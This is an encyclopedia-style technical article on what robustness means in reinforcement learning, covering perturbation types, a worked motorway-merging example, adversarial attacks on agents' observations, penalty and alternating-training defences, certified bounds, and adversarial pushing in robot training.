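# Definitions of robustness in reinforcement learning

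## What a claim of robustness says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward after each action and gradually learning to collect more. Robustness, in this field, is the ability of learned behaviour to keep working when conditions differ from training. Researchers apply the word to a walking robot that stays upright on an unfamiliar floor, an image-reading program that an attacker cannot fool, and a controller whose results hardly vary from one run to the next. These are different properties, and a system can have one without another. The differences matter most for machines that learn in a simulator and then work in the world, such as self-driving cars.

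### States, policies and returns

When a program drives a car onto a motorway from a slip road, the program is the *agent*, and the *environment* is everything it has to deal with: the body of the car, the road surface and the other traffic. Researchers usually model such a problem as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happened. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state in this example must therefore include speeds as well as positions, because positions at one moment don't show whether the lorry behind is closing in.

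A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Training is the search for a good policy. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, remark that reinforcement learning suits problems where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. Merging is such a problem, because a good merge is easy to recognise but hardly anyone could write down the throttle commands that produce it.

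The car never has the state itself, only readings from its cameras and radar, which are called *observations*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the case in which the observation reveals the whole state as a simplification of a more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write that model with one extra function, O(x | s), the probability of observing x when the true state is s. A motorcycle hidden behind a lorry is part of the state but not of the observation. The distinction matters for robustness because a radar fault leaves the traffic unchanged and does harm only if it changes the policy's action, whereas ice on the road changes what every action does.

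The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, which here means one attempt to join the motorway. Later rewards usually count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, on which many learning algorithms rest: the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. So the return belongs to a single drive, and the value is an average over all the drives that might begin from the same point.

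Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π), in the *nominal environment*, the undisturbed environment that the engineers specified for training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) points out that most of the field's successes rest on an unspoken assumption that the test environment is identical to the training environment. Work on robustness drops this assumption, and there is more than one way to do so.

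### Four questions

"This policy is robust" is an unfinished sentence. Anyone who asserts it owes the reader answers to four questions:

1. What may change?
2. Who or what chooses the change?
3. How large may the change be?
4. How does the tester summarise the results?

A *perturbation* is any departure from the nominal environment in the observations, the actions, the physics or the rewards. *RobustRLlib*, a software library and benchmark for robust methods by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists these and adds delays between sensing and acting, and changes in the look or layout of a scene. For the merging car, examples include a fogged lens, a worn brake, a wet road, a command that arrives a fifth of a second late, and unfamiliar lane markings. Researchers disagree about which changes to include. Schott and colleagues leave out rewards because an agent uses its reward function only in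 training, so changing it cannot affect a finished policy. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) include rewards because they also consider attackers who corrupt the training itself. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) sort changes by five components of the interaction. They object to calling a method robust after testing it under changes to only a few of these components, and they want every claim to specify which components changed and under what conditions.

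Perturbations may be random or chosen by an adversary. *Random noise* comes from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the policy, while an *adversary* is a process that chooses perturbations to lower the policy's return. Schott and colleagues write Φ(φ | π) for the probability of an alteration φ given the policy π. This probability depends on π when an adversary chooses the alteration, but not when the alteration is random noise. Chen and colleagues include a further mode, in which the tester sets a parameter, such as friction, to a stated level. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts the whole field by the target of the perturbation and the treatment of the adversary. These two axes may be enough for sorting algorithms, but they are too few for judging a result.

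These definitions don't specify the size of the perturbations. A *perturbation budget* limits how large or how frequent they may be. For sensor attacks, it is often a bound ε on the distance between the true reading and the false one. For altered physics, researchers usually use an *uncertainty set*, the set of environments over which they take a worst case. The choice of set strongly affects the resulting policy. Zhang and colleagues warn that too large a set can make the policy over-cautious, while too small a set can make it risky.

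Then there is the summary. A tester who has run a policy many times can report the mean return, the *return variance* (how widely the returns of one fixed policy spread over many runs) or the *worst-case return*, which is the lowest expected return over the uncertainty set or over all adversaries within the budget. CVaR, the average over the worst few percent of episodes, lies somewhere between the mean and the very worst episode. The robust Markov decision process, the classical formal model, builds the worst case into training, and seeks

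max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

where P is one possible set of physical laws for the environment and 𝒫 is the uncertainty set.

Some authors reserve the word "robust" for this kind of objective. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, call a policy robust if it maximises reward while considering a bad or even adversarial model. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, explicitly distinguish robust reinforcement learning from maximising the average reward across many environments. Domain randomization trains a policy to maximise this average over many randomly drawn versions of a simulator, so by their account it falls outside the field. Schott and colleagues nevertheless include it among the robust methods, as do Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark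 scores every method by an average over perturbations. The disagreement is only about the fourth question, and readers could not detect it from the word "robust" alone.

There is also no standard metric for robustness, which Zhang and colleagues call a severe problem. They propose varying a physical quantity across a range, plotting the return against it, and dividing the area under the curve by the width of the range. The result is again an average, so a policy can score well and still fail at one end of the range. The choice of what to measure matters as much as the method of averaging. In a simulated task from Chen and colleagues, a robot arm is supposed to open a drawer while keeping its joints within their limits. Two methods reached 99.6 percent on task performance, but one kept within the allowance for joint-limit violations in 84 percent of episodes and the other in none.

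### The merging example

A small calculation shows how far the four answers can pull apart. All its numbers are invented.

The car reaches the end of the slip road and makes one decision, to merge or to wait. The gap in the traffic is large with probability 0.8 and small with probability 0.2. Merging gives a reward of 10 if the gap is large and −100 if it is small, while waiting gives 4 in either case. Since there is only one decision, the return equals the reward and discounting has no effect. Policy G merges when the sensor indicates a large gap and otherwise waits. Policy W always waits.

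In the nominal environment the sensor is always right, so G earns 10 in the 80 percent of cases with a large gap and 4 in the rest. Its mean return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Its returns are either 1.2 above this mean or 4.8 below it, so their variance is 0.8 × 1.44 + 0.2 × 23.04 = 5.76. W always earns 4, so the variance of its returns is zero.

Now suppose the sensor is wrong at random 5 percent of the time. G merges into a large gap with probability 0.76, waits (sometimes needlessly) with probability 0.23, and drives into a small gap with probability 0.01. On average, G earns 0.76 × 10 + 0.23 × 4 − 0.01 × 100 = 7.52. W ignores the sensor, so it still earns 4.

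An adversary who controls the sensor reports every large gap as small, so that G waits, and every small gap as large, so that G crashes. G then earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 100 = −16.8 on average, while W still earns 4.

In the last case, the sensor works again but the road is wet. The reward is now 8 for merging into a large gap and −20 for waiting, because a car that has stopped on a wet slip road struggles to get back up to speed and may be hit from behind. These changed rewards stand in for changed physics. G's expected reward is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20 = 2.4, and W's is −20.

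| Condition | Policy G | Policy W |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment, mean return | 8.8 | 4 |
| Nominal environment, return variance | 5.76 | 0 |
| Sensor wrong at random 5% of the time, mean return | 7.52 | 4 |
| Adversary controls the sensor, mean return | −16.8 | 4 |
| Wet road, mean return | 2.4 | −20 |

G is the better policy under random noise and on the wet road, while W is better against the adversary. No policy can guarantee more than 4 there, because the car can't get useful information from a sensor the adversary controls. W also has lower variance, but few people would judge a driver on variance alone. A common compromise is to score a policy by its mean minus λ times its variance, where λ expresses how much the engineer dislikes variance. W then wins only if 8.8 − 5.76λ is less than 4, which means λ must exceed about 0.83. Low variance also doesn't guarantee good results.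 On the wet road, W has zero variance because it earns −20 every time.

The budget can also reverse the conclusion. With random errors at rate e, the mean of G is 8.8 − 25.6e, which stays above W's 4 until the sensor is wrong in nearly 19 percent of cases. An adversary that may falsify the report in only 5 percent of episodes, but may pick which ones, will pick episodes with small gaps. Each false report there lowers G's score by 104 points, so the mean falls to 8.8 − 0.05 × 104 = 3.6, below W. Random errors at the same 5 percent rate leave the mean at 7.52.

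Random noise also changes which car ranks higher on spread. One collision in a hundred episodes lowers the mean only slightly, but it raises the variance of G from 5.76 to about 123, and W then ranks higher for any λ above roughly 0.03. Two engineers testing for spread, one with a perfect sensor and the other with a slightly faulty one, could easily recommend different cars.

### How surveys use the word

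The literature uses "robust" for several rows of that table at once. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Moos and colleagues (2022) define robustness as the "ability to cope with variations or uncertainty of one's environment", and specify that in reinforcement learning the uncertainty concerns the dynamics, such as varying physical parameters. Their example is the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on the real system. By that definition, the wet road is the test of robustness, and G does better on it than W. But the introduction also sorts robust methods into four groups, one of which defends against an adversary who distorts what the agent perceives, and that is the row in which G loses. Moos and colleagues group the two together because, from the agent's side, a false observation that provokes a wrong action looks like a change in the dynamics.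 This reasoning is mathematically sound, but it does not make G any safer from an adversary who distorts its observations. They also discuss links between robustness and risk-based objectives, which take the spread of returns into account.

Schott and colleagues also begin by presenting robustness as the ability to maintain performance in deployment despite changes in the dynamics, and they too use the move from simulator to reality as their example. They then turn to perturbations that an attacker designs to mislead a neural network, and propose training against such attacks as a remedy for both problems. Whether this training remedies both is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't follow from the definition.

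Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez collect definitions of robustness to show the lack of consensus. They trace the term to Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, who used it for learning that takes input disturbance and modelling errors into account. They propose a broader definition, in which robust methods cope with, or reduce sensitivity to, all the relevant sources of uncertainty, including uncertainty in any information the agent receives.

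A claim of robustness depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". Suppose that the road may be dry or wet, that an adversary may control the sensor in either case, and that "coping" means a high worst-case return. G's worst-case return is then −36, on the wet road, and W's is −20. A third policy, which always merges without consulting the sensor, gets a return of −12 on the dry road and −13.6 on the wet one (if the penalty for a collision is still 100). It has the best worst case of the three, but it crashes in one attempt out of five. Schott and colleagues describe this problem more generally, explaining that training with an extremely large uncertainty set leads to a trivial policy that gives every action the same probability in every state.

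## Noise and attacks on what the agent observes

The adversary in the merging example had almost total control of the sensor, since it could report any gap as its opposite. An attacker can greatly harm a trained neural network's performance with far less control. Researchers in image recognition already knew that a change too slight for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a picture, and they called such altered pictures *adversarial examples*. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They used three different learning algorithms to train policies to play four Atari video games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). They then altered only the images that the trained policies received, not the policies themselves.

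Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), came from image recognition too. The policy's input is the last four frames of the game, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For every pixel, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening it would weaken the policy's preference for its favourite action, and then shifts the pixel by a small amount ε in that direction:

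η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, x the input, θ the weights of the network and y its output. J is a loss that grows as the policy gives less weight to the action it ranks highest. The method assumes this action is good, which is reasonable for a well-trained policy.

With ε at 0.001, the return fell by half or more in many of the cases. One step of grey in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the picture in that format would erase a perturbation this small. Putting the same total change into a few pixels lowered the return even more. In Pong, this version of the attack added a fake ball below the real one. The attacker did not need the network itself, because perturbations computed from another policy for the same game also lowered the return, though by less. The drop was smaller still if the other policy came from a different learning algorithm.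 Each average is over only ten games, but the drops are too large for that to matter much.

### Why random noise is the weaker test

Adding random noise to a policy's observations tests it against bad sensors but reveals little about how it would handle an attack. Suppose a network adds up 100 inputs, each with weight 1, and picks its action according to the sum. Every input is then shifted by either +ε or −ε. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel. Each shift has variance ε², so the sum has variance 100ε² and typically moves by the square root of that, 10ε. An adversary with the same limit of ε per input can give every shift the same sign and move the sum by 100ε.

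Random signs would achieve half of the adversary's effect in the harmful direction only if at least 75 of the 100 matched the adversary's, which has a probability of about three in ten million. A tester who tried a million noisy observations would probably never see it. The gap widens with the size of the input, because the typical effect of random signs grows with √n, while the adversary's grows with n. For the 28,224 numbers in Huang and colleagues' four frames, the adversary's effect is 168 times as large. Real networks have unequal weights and are not linear, so these figures are only a guide. But Huang and colleagues note that deep networks are often linear over surprisingly large regions, which is why FGSM works.

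*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) measured the gap on Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, while noise of up to 0.05 damaged its performance severely. FGSM succeeded with changes of 0.001 per pixel. The images had 42 by 42 pixels, so the calculation predicts a ratio of 42, and the experiment gives roughly 50. The agreement is partly luck, because the random noise only brightened pixels, whereas the calculation assumes shifts in both directions.

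An adversary can also choose when to attack. Many agents learn to estimate the value of each state, and Kos and Song used these estimates to attack only when the agent was close to scoring. This was very effective and involved attacking about 120 frames per episode, whereas attacking every tenth frame involved about 125 and had little effect. Timing is also why the merging car lost more to a 5 percent adversary than to a 5 percent error rate.

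### The state-adversarial model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a formal model, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. (The lead author is Huan Zhang, not the Zhang who proposed measuring robustness by the area under a curve.) It adds one thing to an ordinary Markov decision process, a set B(s) of false states that the adversary may present when the true state is s. Each time step then runs as follows:

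1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks a state ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent receives ν(s) and draws its action from π(· | ν(s)).
4. The environment pays a reward and moves to a new state, both according to the action and the true state s.

The last step distinguishes this model from those in which an adversary pushes the robot or changes the floor's friction. In the experiments, B(s) contains every state in which each reading is within ε of its true value.

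The aim is a policy with the best return against its own worst adversary:

max over π of min over ν of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with ν(s) in B(s) for every s

A partially observable Markov decision process can't model an adversary whose choices depend on the policy, because the process's observation probabilities are fixed in advance.

The inner half of the problem is surprisingly tractable. Hold the policy fixed, and from the adversary's side it becomes just another part of the environment. The adversary has states (the true ones), actions (the false states it may present) and rewards (the agent's, with the sign reversed). That is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Its solution obeys a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

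V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from any guess, converges on the policy's worst-case value in each state. A fixed policy therefore always has a strongest adversary, which never needs to randomise. Unlike FGSM, which targets only the current action, this adversary also accounts for later states, so it will allow a good action if that leads the agent to a worse state.

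The outer half of the problem is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is at least as good as any other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a three-state example to show that such a policy may not exist when an adversary alters the agent's observations. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next state in a cycle. It receives a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can make any state look like any other.

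Without an adversary, the best policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two. It collects 1 at every step, for a return of 100. With an adversary, its return is 0, because the adversary presents state 2 when the agent is in state 1 and presents state 1 the rest of the time. A policy that tosses a coin to choose its action in every state gets 50 from any start, and the adversary can't change this because the policy ignores what it observes. A policy that always stays gets 100 from states 2 and 3 and 0 from state 1.

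None of these policies is best from every starting state, and no other policy is either. The agent keeps the full 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it never moves there. But it earns nothing from state 1 unless it sometimes moves in response to some observation, and the adversary can then present that observation in states 2 and 3. So there may be no *stationary* policy (one that depends only on the current observation and never changes) that is optimal from every starting state. An engineer who knows where episodes begin can still compare policies by their worst-case return from there.

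### Penalising changes of action

If a false observation does harm only by changing the action, a natural defence is to train the policy so that nearby observations lead to nearly the same action. Zhang and colleagues (2020) support this with a bound. Call the *total variation distance* between two action distributions D. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The most that the strongest adversary can take from any state's value is then at most

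α × (the largest D between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all s and all ŝ in B(s))

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward in absolute size. As a guarantee this is nearly useless. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no two discounted returns can differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound is informative only when D is below about 0.01. What it does provide is a reason to keep D small.

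The defence therefore adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

κ × Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

The sum runs over the states met in training, and κ sets the penalty's weight. For robots with continuous actions, D is the squared difference between the average actions. For Atari, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the penalty applies when some allowed false image could make another action rank highest.

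The maximum inside the sum is hard to compute. Ordinary gradient search cannot start from the true state, because both the difference and its slope are zero there. The researchers tried two ways around this. One adds randomness to the search, which usually finds a bad ŝ but may miss the worst one. The other, a *convex relaxation*, replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler constraints and calculates an upper limit on the difference for any ŝ.

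In the merging example, if B(s) contains both "large" and "small", a policy escapes the penalty completely only by ignoring the sensor.

In the Atari tests, the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255, one step of grey. In Pong, an ordinary agent trained with deep Q-learning (DQN, which estimates the return of each action) got the maximum score of 21 without an attack and the minimum of −21 under attack. An agent trained with the penalty and convex relaxation scored 21 in both cases. In Freeway, the attack reduced the ordinary agent's score from 34 to 0, while the penalised agent's stayed at 30. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's score fell from 1,308 to 56 and the penalised agent's from 1,235 to 1,232.

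The simulated robots were harder. Hopper is a one-legged robot, Walker2d has two legs, and Humanoid has a full body described by 376 numbers. All three learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for continuous control. The budgets apply to normalised readings, so they are not in metres or degrees. The table gives mean returns over 50 episodes. The penalised agents were trained with the jolted search.

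| Robot | Budget ε | Agent | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | Penalised | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | Penalised | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | Ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | Penalised | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

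All six agents would have passed a test that used only random noise. The ordinary Humanoid agent did slightly better with noise than without it, but an attack with the same budget cut its return by more than four fifths. The strongest attacks were new. *Robust Sarsa* learns how good each action is for the policy under attack, then searches for the false state that makes the policy choose the worst action. A second attack searches for the false state that changes the action most, and a third combines the two.

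The penalty helped in every environment tested, but only the Humanoid agent performed nearly as well under attack as without it. Because results vary widely between training runs, the team also trained each kind of agent at least 15 times. Most of the penalised agents withstood attack better than the ordinary ones.

### An adversary that learns alongside the agent

The 2020 attacks still relied on shortcuts. If the strongest adversary is the solution to a reinforcement-learning problem, one can train it like any other agent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) does this. The adversary is a neural network that takes the true state as input and outputs a shift to the agent's observation, which the program clips to the budget. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Training it requires running the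 agent many times, but doesn't require access to the agent's weights or gradients.

The agents did much worse against the learned adversary. On Ant, a four-legged robot, Robust Sarsa reduced an ordinary agent's return from 5,687 to 268, and the robot more or less stopped moving. The learned adversary reduced the return to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way.

*Alternating training with learned adversaries* is a defence in which the agent and the adversary take turns training, each against a fixed opponent, starting with the agent. In the experiments, each side made one update per turn.

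The team also gave the agent a memory. With the adversary fixed, the agent faces a partially observable problem, in which earlier observations help it work out the true state. They illustrated this in a small grid world, where the adversary could misreport the agent's position by one square. The best memoryless policy for the undisturbed grid repeatedly walked into a trap, while a policy with a memory of eight internal states almost cancelled the adversary's effect. The example involved no neural network, so it shows that an agent can be vulnerable because its strategy relies on accurate observations, even if the way it processes them is not fragile.

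The next table gives mean returns without an attack and under the strongest of six kinds of attack. For each method, the team trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The method in the last column combines alternating training, memory and the earlier penalty. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot.

| Robot | Budget ε | Ordinary | Penalised | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
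| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 → 636 | 3,705 → 1,076 | 3,291 → 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 3,842 → 3,239 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 → −872 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 5,359 → 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 → −660 | 3,632 → 3,028 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

The combination of alternating training, memory and the penalty earns the highest returns under attack on all four robots, though the parts contribute unequally. On Ant, alternating training alone earned 33, adding memory raised this to 716, and adding the penalty as well raised it to 3,765. Memory without alternating training didn't help on Ant (−513). On Hopper and Walker2d, by contrast, alternating training with memory did better than the penalty alone. Some of the margins are uncertain, since the combination's returns under attack on Hopper had a mean of 1,772 and a standard deviation of 802.

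### Certified lower bounds

The return measured under an attack is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, because a better adversary may exist. A *certificate* is a proof that no adversary within the budget can push the return below a stated lower limit.

The simplest certificates cover one action at a time. Convex relaxation can sometimes prove that no allowed false image would change the agent's choice. For the penalised Atari agents, it proved this at every step of Pong and Freeway, at 98 percent of steps in BankHeist and at 48 percent in RoadRunner. If every step is certified, the return is certified too, at least for the starting positions tested. Otherwise, certifying the return requires checking every combination of actions that the adversary might provoke. With three possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps, that means about 3.5 billion episodes.

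Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total return directly and let individual actions change. Their agent adds random noise of its own, with standard deviation σ, to every observation before acting on it. The noise blurs the difference between a true observation and a slightly false one, so a small perturbation can't change the agent's behaviour by much. The budget B now limits the whole episode: square every change to every observation, add them all up, and the square root of the total must not exceed B. The adversary may spend this as it likes, and may adapt to what has happened so far. If the smoothed agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

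Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An agent that wins 90 percent of its games keeps at least 61 percent if B equals σ, and at least 24 percent if B is twice σ. To get a bound on the mean return, one applies the same formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score.

The proof covers an adversary that reacts to the agent's noise, which earlier results for image classifiers did not. It shows that, in the worst case, such an adversary can do no better than use its whole budget on the first number of the first observation. The bound is tight, meaning that some environment and policy attain it, so improving it would require assumptions about the task.

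In Pong and in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the certified minimum return for the smoothed agents was higher than the return that undefended agents achieved under a real attack, so the guarantee has some practical value. But the method adds noise during both training and use, and each certificate required 10,000 episodes. The main Pong test ended after a single point, and Kumar and colleagues report that the certificates do not scale to the length of a full game.

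Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by one grey level uses about 0.33 of the budget, and doing so for the hundred or so frames of one point uses about 3.3. For the 61 percent guarantee above, σ would also have to be about 3.3, on images whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and no agent could make out the ball through that much noise. The certificates and the Atari attacks both concern small perturbations, but the attacks have a budget for each frame, whereas the certificates have one budget for the whole episode.

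Later work has refined these bounds. *CROP* (2021) includes bounds on the mean return, a chosen percentile of the return, and the return of a single run. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains tighter bounds and confirms that increasing the noise σ makes the policy more robust until the noise reduces the reward too much.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify an objective that also penalizes a policy for the spread of its returns. They find that moderate risk aversion in training generally raises the certified minimum, especially for large perturbation budgets, but that too much lowers it again because the policy becomes overcautious. Their tests use a simulated moon lander, Cartpole and a machine-replacement problem, so as of September 2026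 this kind of certification was still limited to small tasks. Their derivation also assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Some of the budgets look too large for the method. If σ is the 0.05 they quote for the moon lander's noise, their formula already allows the true and false observations to be almost completely distinguishable at a budget of 0.3, so the certificate excludes very little.

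### Budgets, stronger attacks and lost return

It is unclear who would carry out such attacks, since someone who can rewrite every input to a robot's policy could presumably do simpler and worse things. The smallest of Huang and colleagues' perturbations would be lost in conversion to an ordinary image file, so to use them an attacker would have to alter the image in software, after the camera has captured it.

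Defenders of the model argue that attackers need less access than it seems, since perturbations transfer between policies and an adversary can be trained without seeing inside the network. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might one day mislead a car in the same way, though they did not test this. Defenders also argue that the adversary need not be a person. Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat it as a stand-in for the worst sensor error within known limits, such as a GPS reading that is off by a few metres in the most dangerous direction.

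The second reply is weaker than it appears. Sensor errors aren't targeted, as the calculation with 100 inputs shows, or timed for when the agent is about to score. A policy that withstands the adversary will also withstand any errors within the same limits, at least on average, but one that fails may still be safe with a real sensor. For ordinary sensor noise, it is better to test with the sensor's actual errors, over enough episodes to catch the rare bad ones. The adversarial test is appropriate when someone may tamper with the input, or when nobody knows how the errors are distributed.

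The second problem is that defences have often failed against later attacks. Kos and Song found that retraining an agent on FGSM images, or even on random noise, made it more resistant to FGSM. But Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a Pong agent with half its frames attacked, and it scored 10 without an attack and −21 under a stronger one. Their own penalty worked better, but an Ant agent trained with it scored 3,412 under the Robust Sarsa attack and only 2,511 under the learned adversary a year later.

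Even the same named attack can give different results, because an agent's return under attack depends partly on how well someone tuned the attack. Both papers report on a penalised Walker2d agent with a return of about 4,487 and a standard deviation of about 61, apparently the same trained agent. Robust Sarsa reduced its return to 2,168 in the first paper but only to 3,808 in the second.

The standard response is certification, which Li and colleagues present as the way to end the cycle of new attacks and new defences. They still list adversarial training and penalties like the one from 2020 as the two widely used practical defences, and they note that researchers have since devised attacks adapted to such defences. For now, strong evidence is available only for small problems, and larger ones have to rely on weaker evidence. Kumar and colleagues found that their smoothed agents withstood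 a real attack far better than the certificate guaranteed, but they could not tell whether the certificate was too pessimistic or the attack too weak.

The penalty can also lower performance when there is no attack. It cut HalfCheetah's return from 7,117 to 3,632, and on Hopper the largest value of κ left a return of only 1,436. But the penalised Humanoid agent did better than the ordinary one even without an attack, and the same happened on Ant and Walker2d in the 2020 experiments with another learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues (2020) take this as a sign that the penalty can help in tasks with many readings, which are hard to learn anyway.

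When a defence lowers performance in the absence of attacks, whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If an adversary is present in a fraction q of HalfCheetah episodes, the ordinary agent averages 7,117 − 7,777q and the penalised agent 3,632 − 604q. The penalised agent therefore does better only if q exceeds 49 percent. The threshold is 15 percent for the HalfCheetah agent with the combined defence and 7 percent for the Ant agent with the same defence. An engineer who expects attacks to be rarer than the relevant threshold, and who cares only about average performance, would do better to deploy the undefended agent.

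## Disturbed actions and altered physics

An agent with perfect readings can still fail if someone pushes it, its motors deliver less than it commanded, or the floor has less grip than the simulated one. The merging car had this problem on the wet road. Some researchers prepare agents for such changes by disturbing their movements during training, while others alter the transition function itself. These approaches overlap because a push also changes which state comes next.

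### An adversary that pushes

In H-infinity control, a long-established engineering method, the designer looks for a controller that keeps the energy of a machine's error at or below a fixed multiple of the energy of the disturbance, whatever form the disturbance takes. This amounts to a game between the controller and an opponent who picks the disturbance.

Morimoto and Doya brought this game into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), where a "disturber" learns the worst disturbance while an "actor" learns the best control. They tested it on a pendulum. Where the equations of motion are linear, the learned policy agreed with the one derived analytically from H-infinity theory. In the nonlinear task of swinging the pendulum up, the controller coped with changes in weight and friction that an ordinary learned controller could not.

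*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks and simulated robots. Its method, RARL, rests on the premise that extra forces can imitate a simulator's errors. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot moves roughly as if something were pushing its foot backwards. A policy that withstands every force up to some strength should then also withstand moderate errors in mass or friction, without anyone having to list in advance every quantity that could be wrong.

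The adversary is a second neural network that receives the same state as the agent. It pushes on chosen points of the body, such as Hopper's foot or both feet of Walker2d, and its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. Training goes as follows:

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and run the robot with both of them acting at every time step. Use these runs to improve the agent.
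3. Hold the agent fixed and improve the adversary in the same way.
4. Return to step 2.

Alternating training against false observations, introduced four years after RARL, has the same structure. Pinto and colleagues advise against keeping the same adversary throughout training, because the agent could learn to counter only that adversary's behavior. The perturbation budget is the greatest force the adversary may apply. RARL reduces to ordinary training when this limit is zero, and if the limit is too high, the adversary can always stop the agent from doing its task.

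For each robot, the team trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the learning algorithm that RARL uses for both players. The table shows the returns of the best RARL policy and the best TRPO policy without any disturbance. For robots whose mass the team later changed, it also shows the mass used in training.

| Robot | Mass in training | TRPO alone | RARL |
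|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4.89 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.36 | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Hopper | 3.53 | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 3.53 | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Swimmer | – | 358 | 354 |

Pinto and colleagues conclude that RARL does better even without disturbances. That holds for the average over all 50 policies on the four harder tasks, but the best RARL policy beats the best ordinary one on only two of the five tasks. Much of the gain may therefore come from fewer failed training runs. Pinto and colleagues also count this as robustness, although consistency across training runs is a property of the training method, not of any policy it produces.

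In their main tests, Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass, the floor's friction, or both, without training the policies further. When the friction differed from training, the ordinary policies' returns fell significantly, while the RARL policies' returns fell less. When both changed, the RARL policies earned higher returns than the ordinary ones for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah.

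The adversary's behaviour helps explain these results. While Hopper was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against its motion. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upwards, which reduced the friction. The agent had therefore already trained on something like a slippery floor. This supports the premise for friction, but a force on the foot does not closely reproduce the effects of a longer leg or a delayed command.

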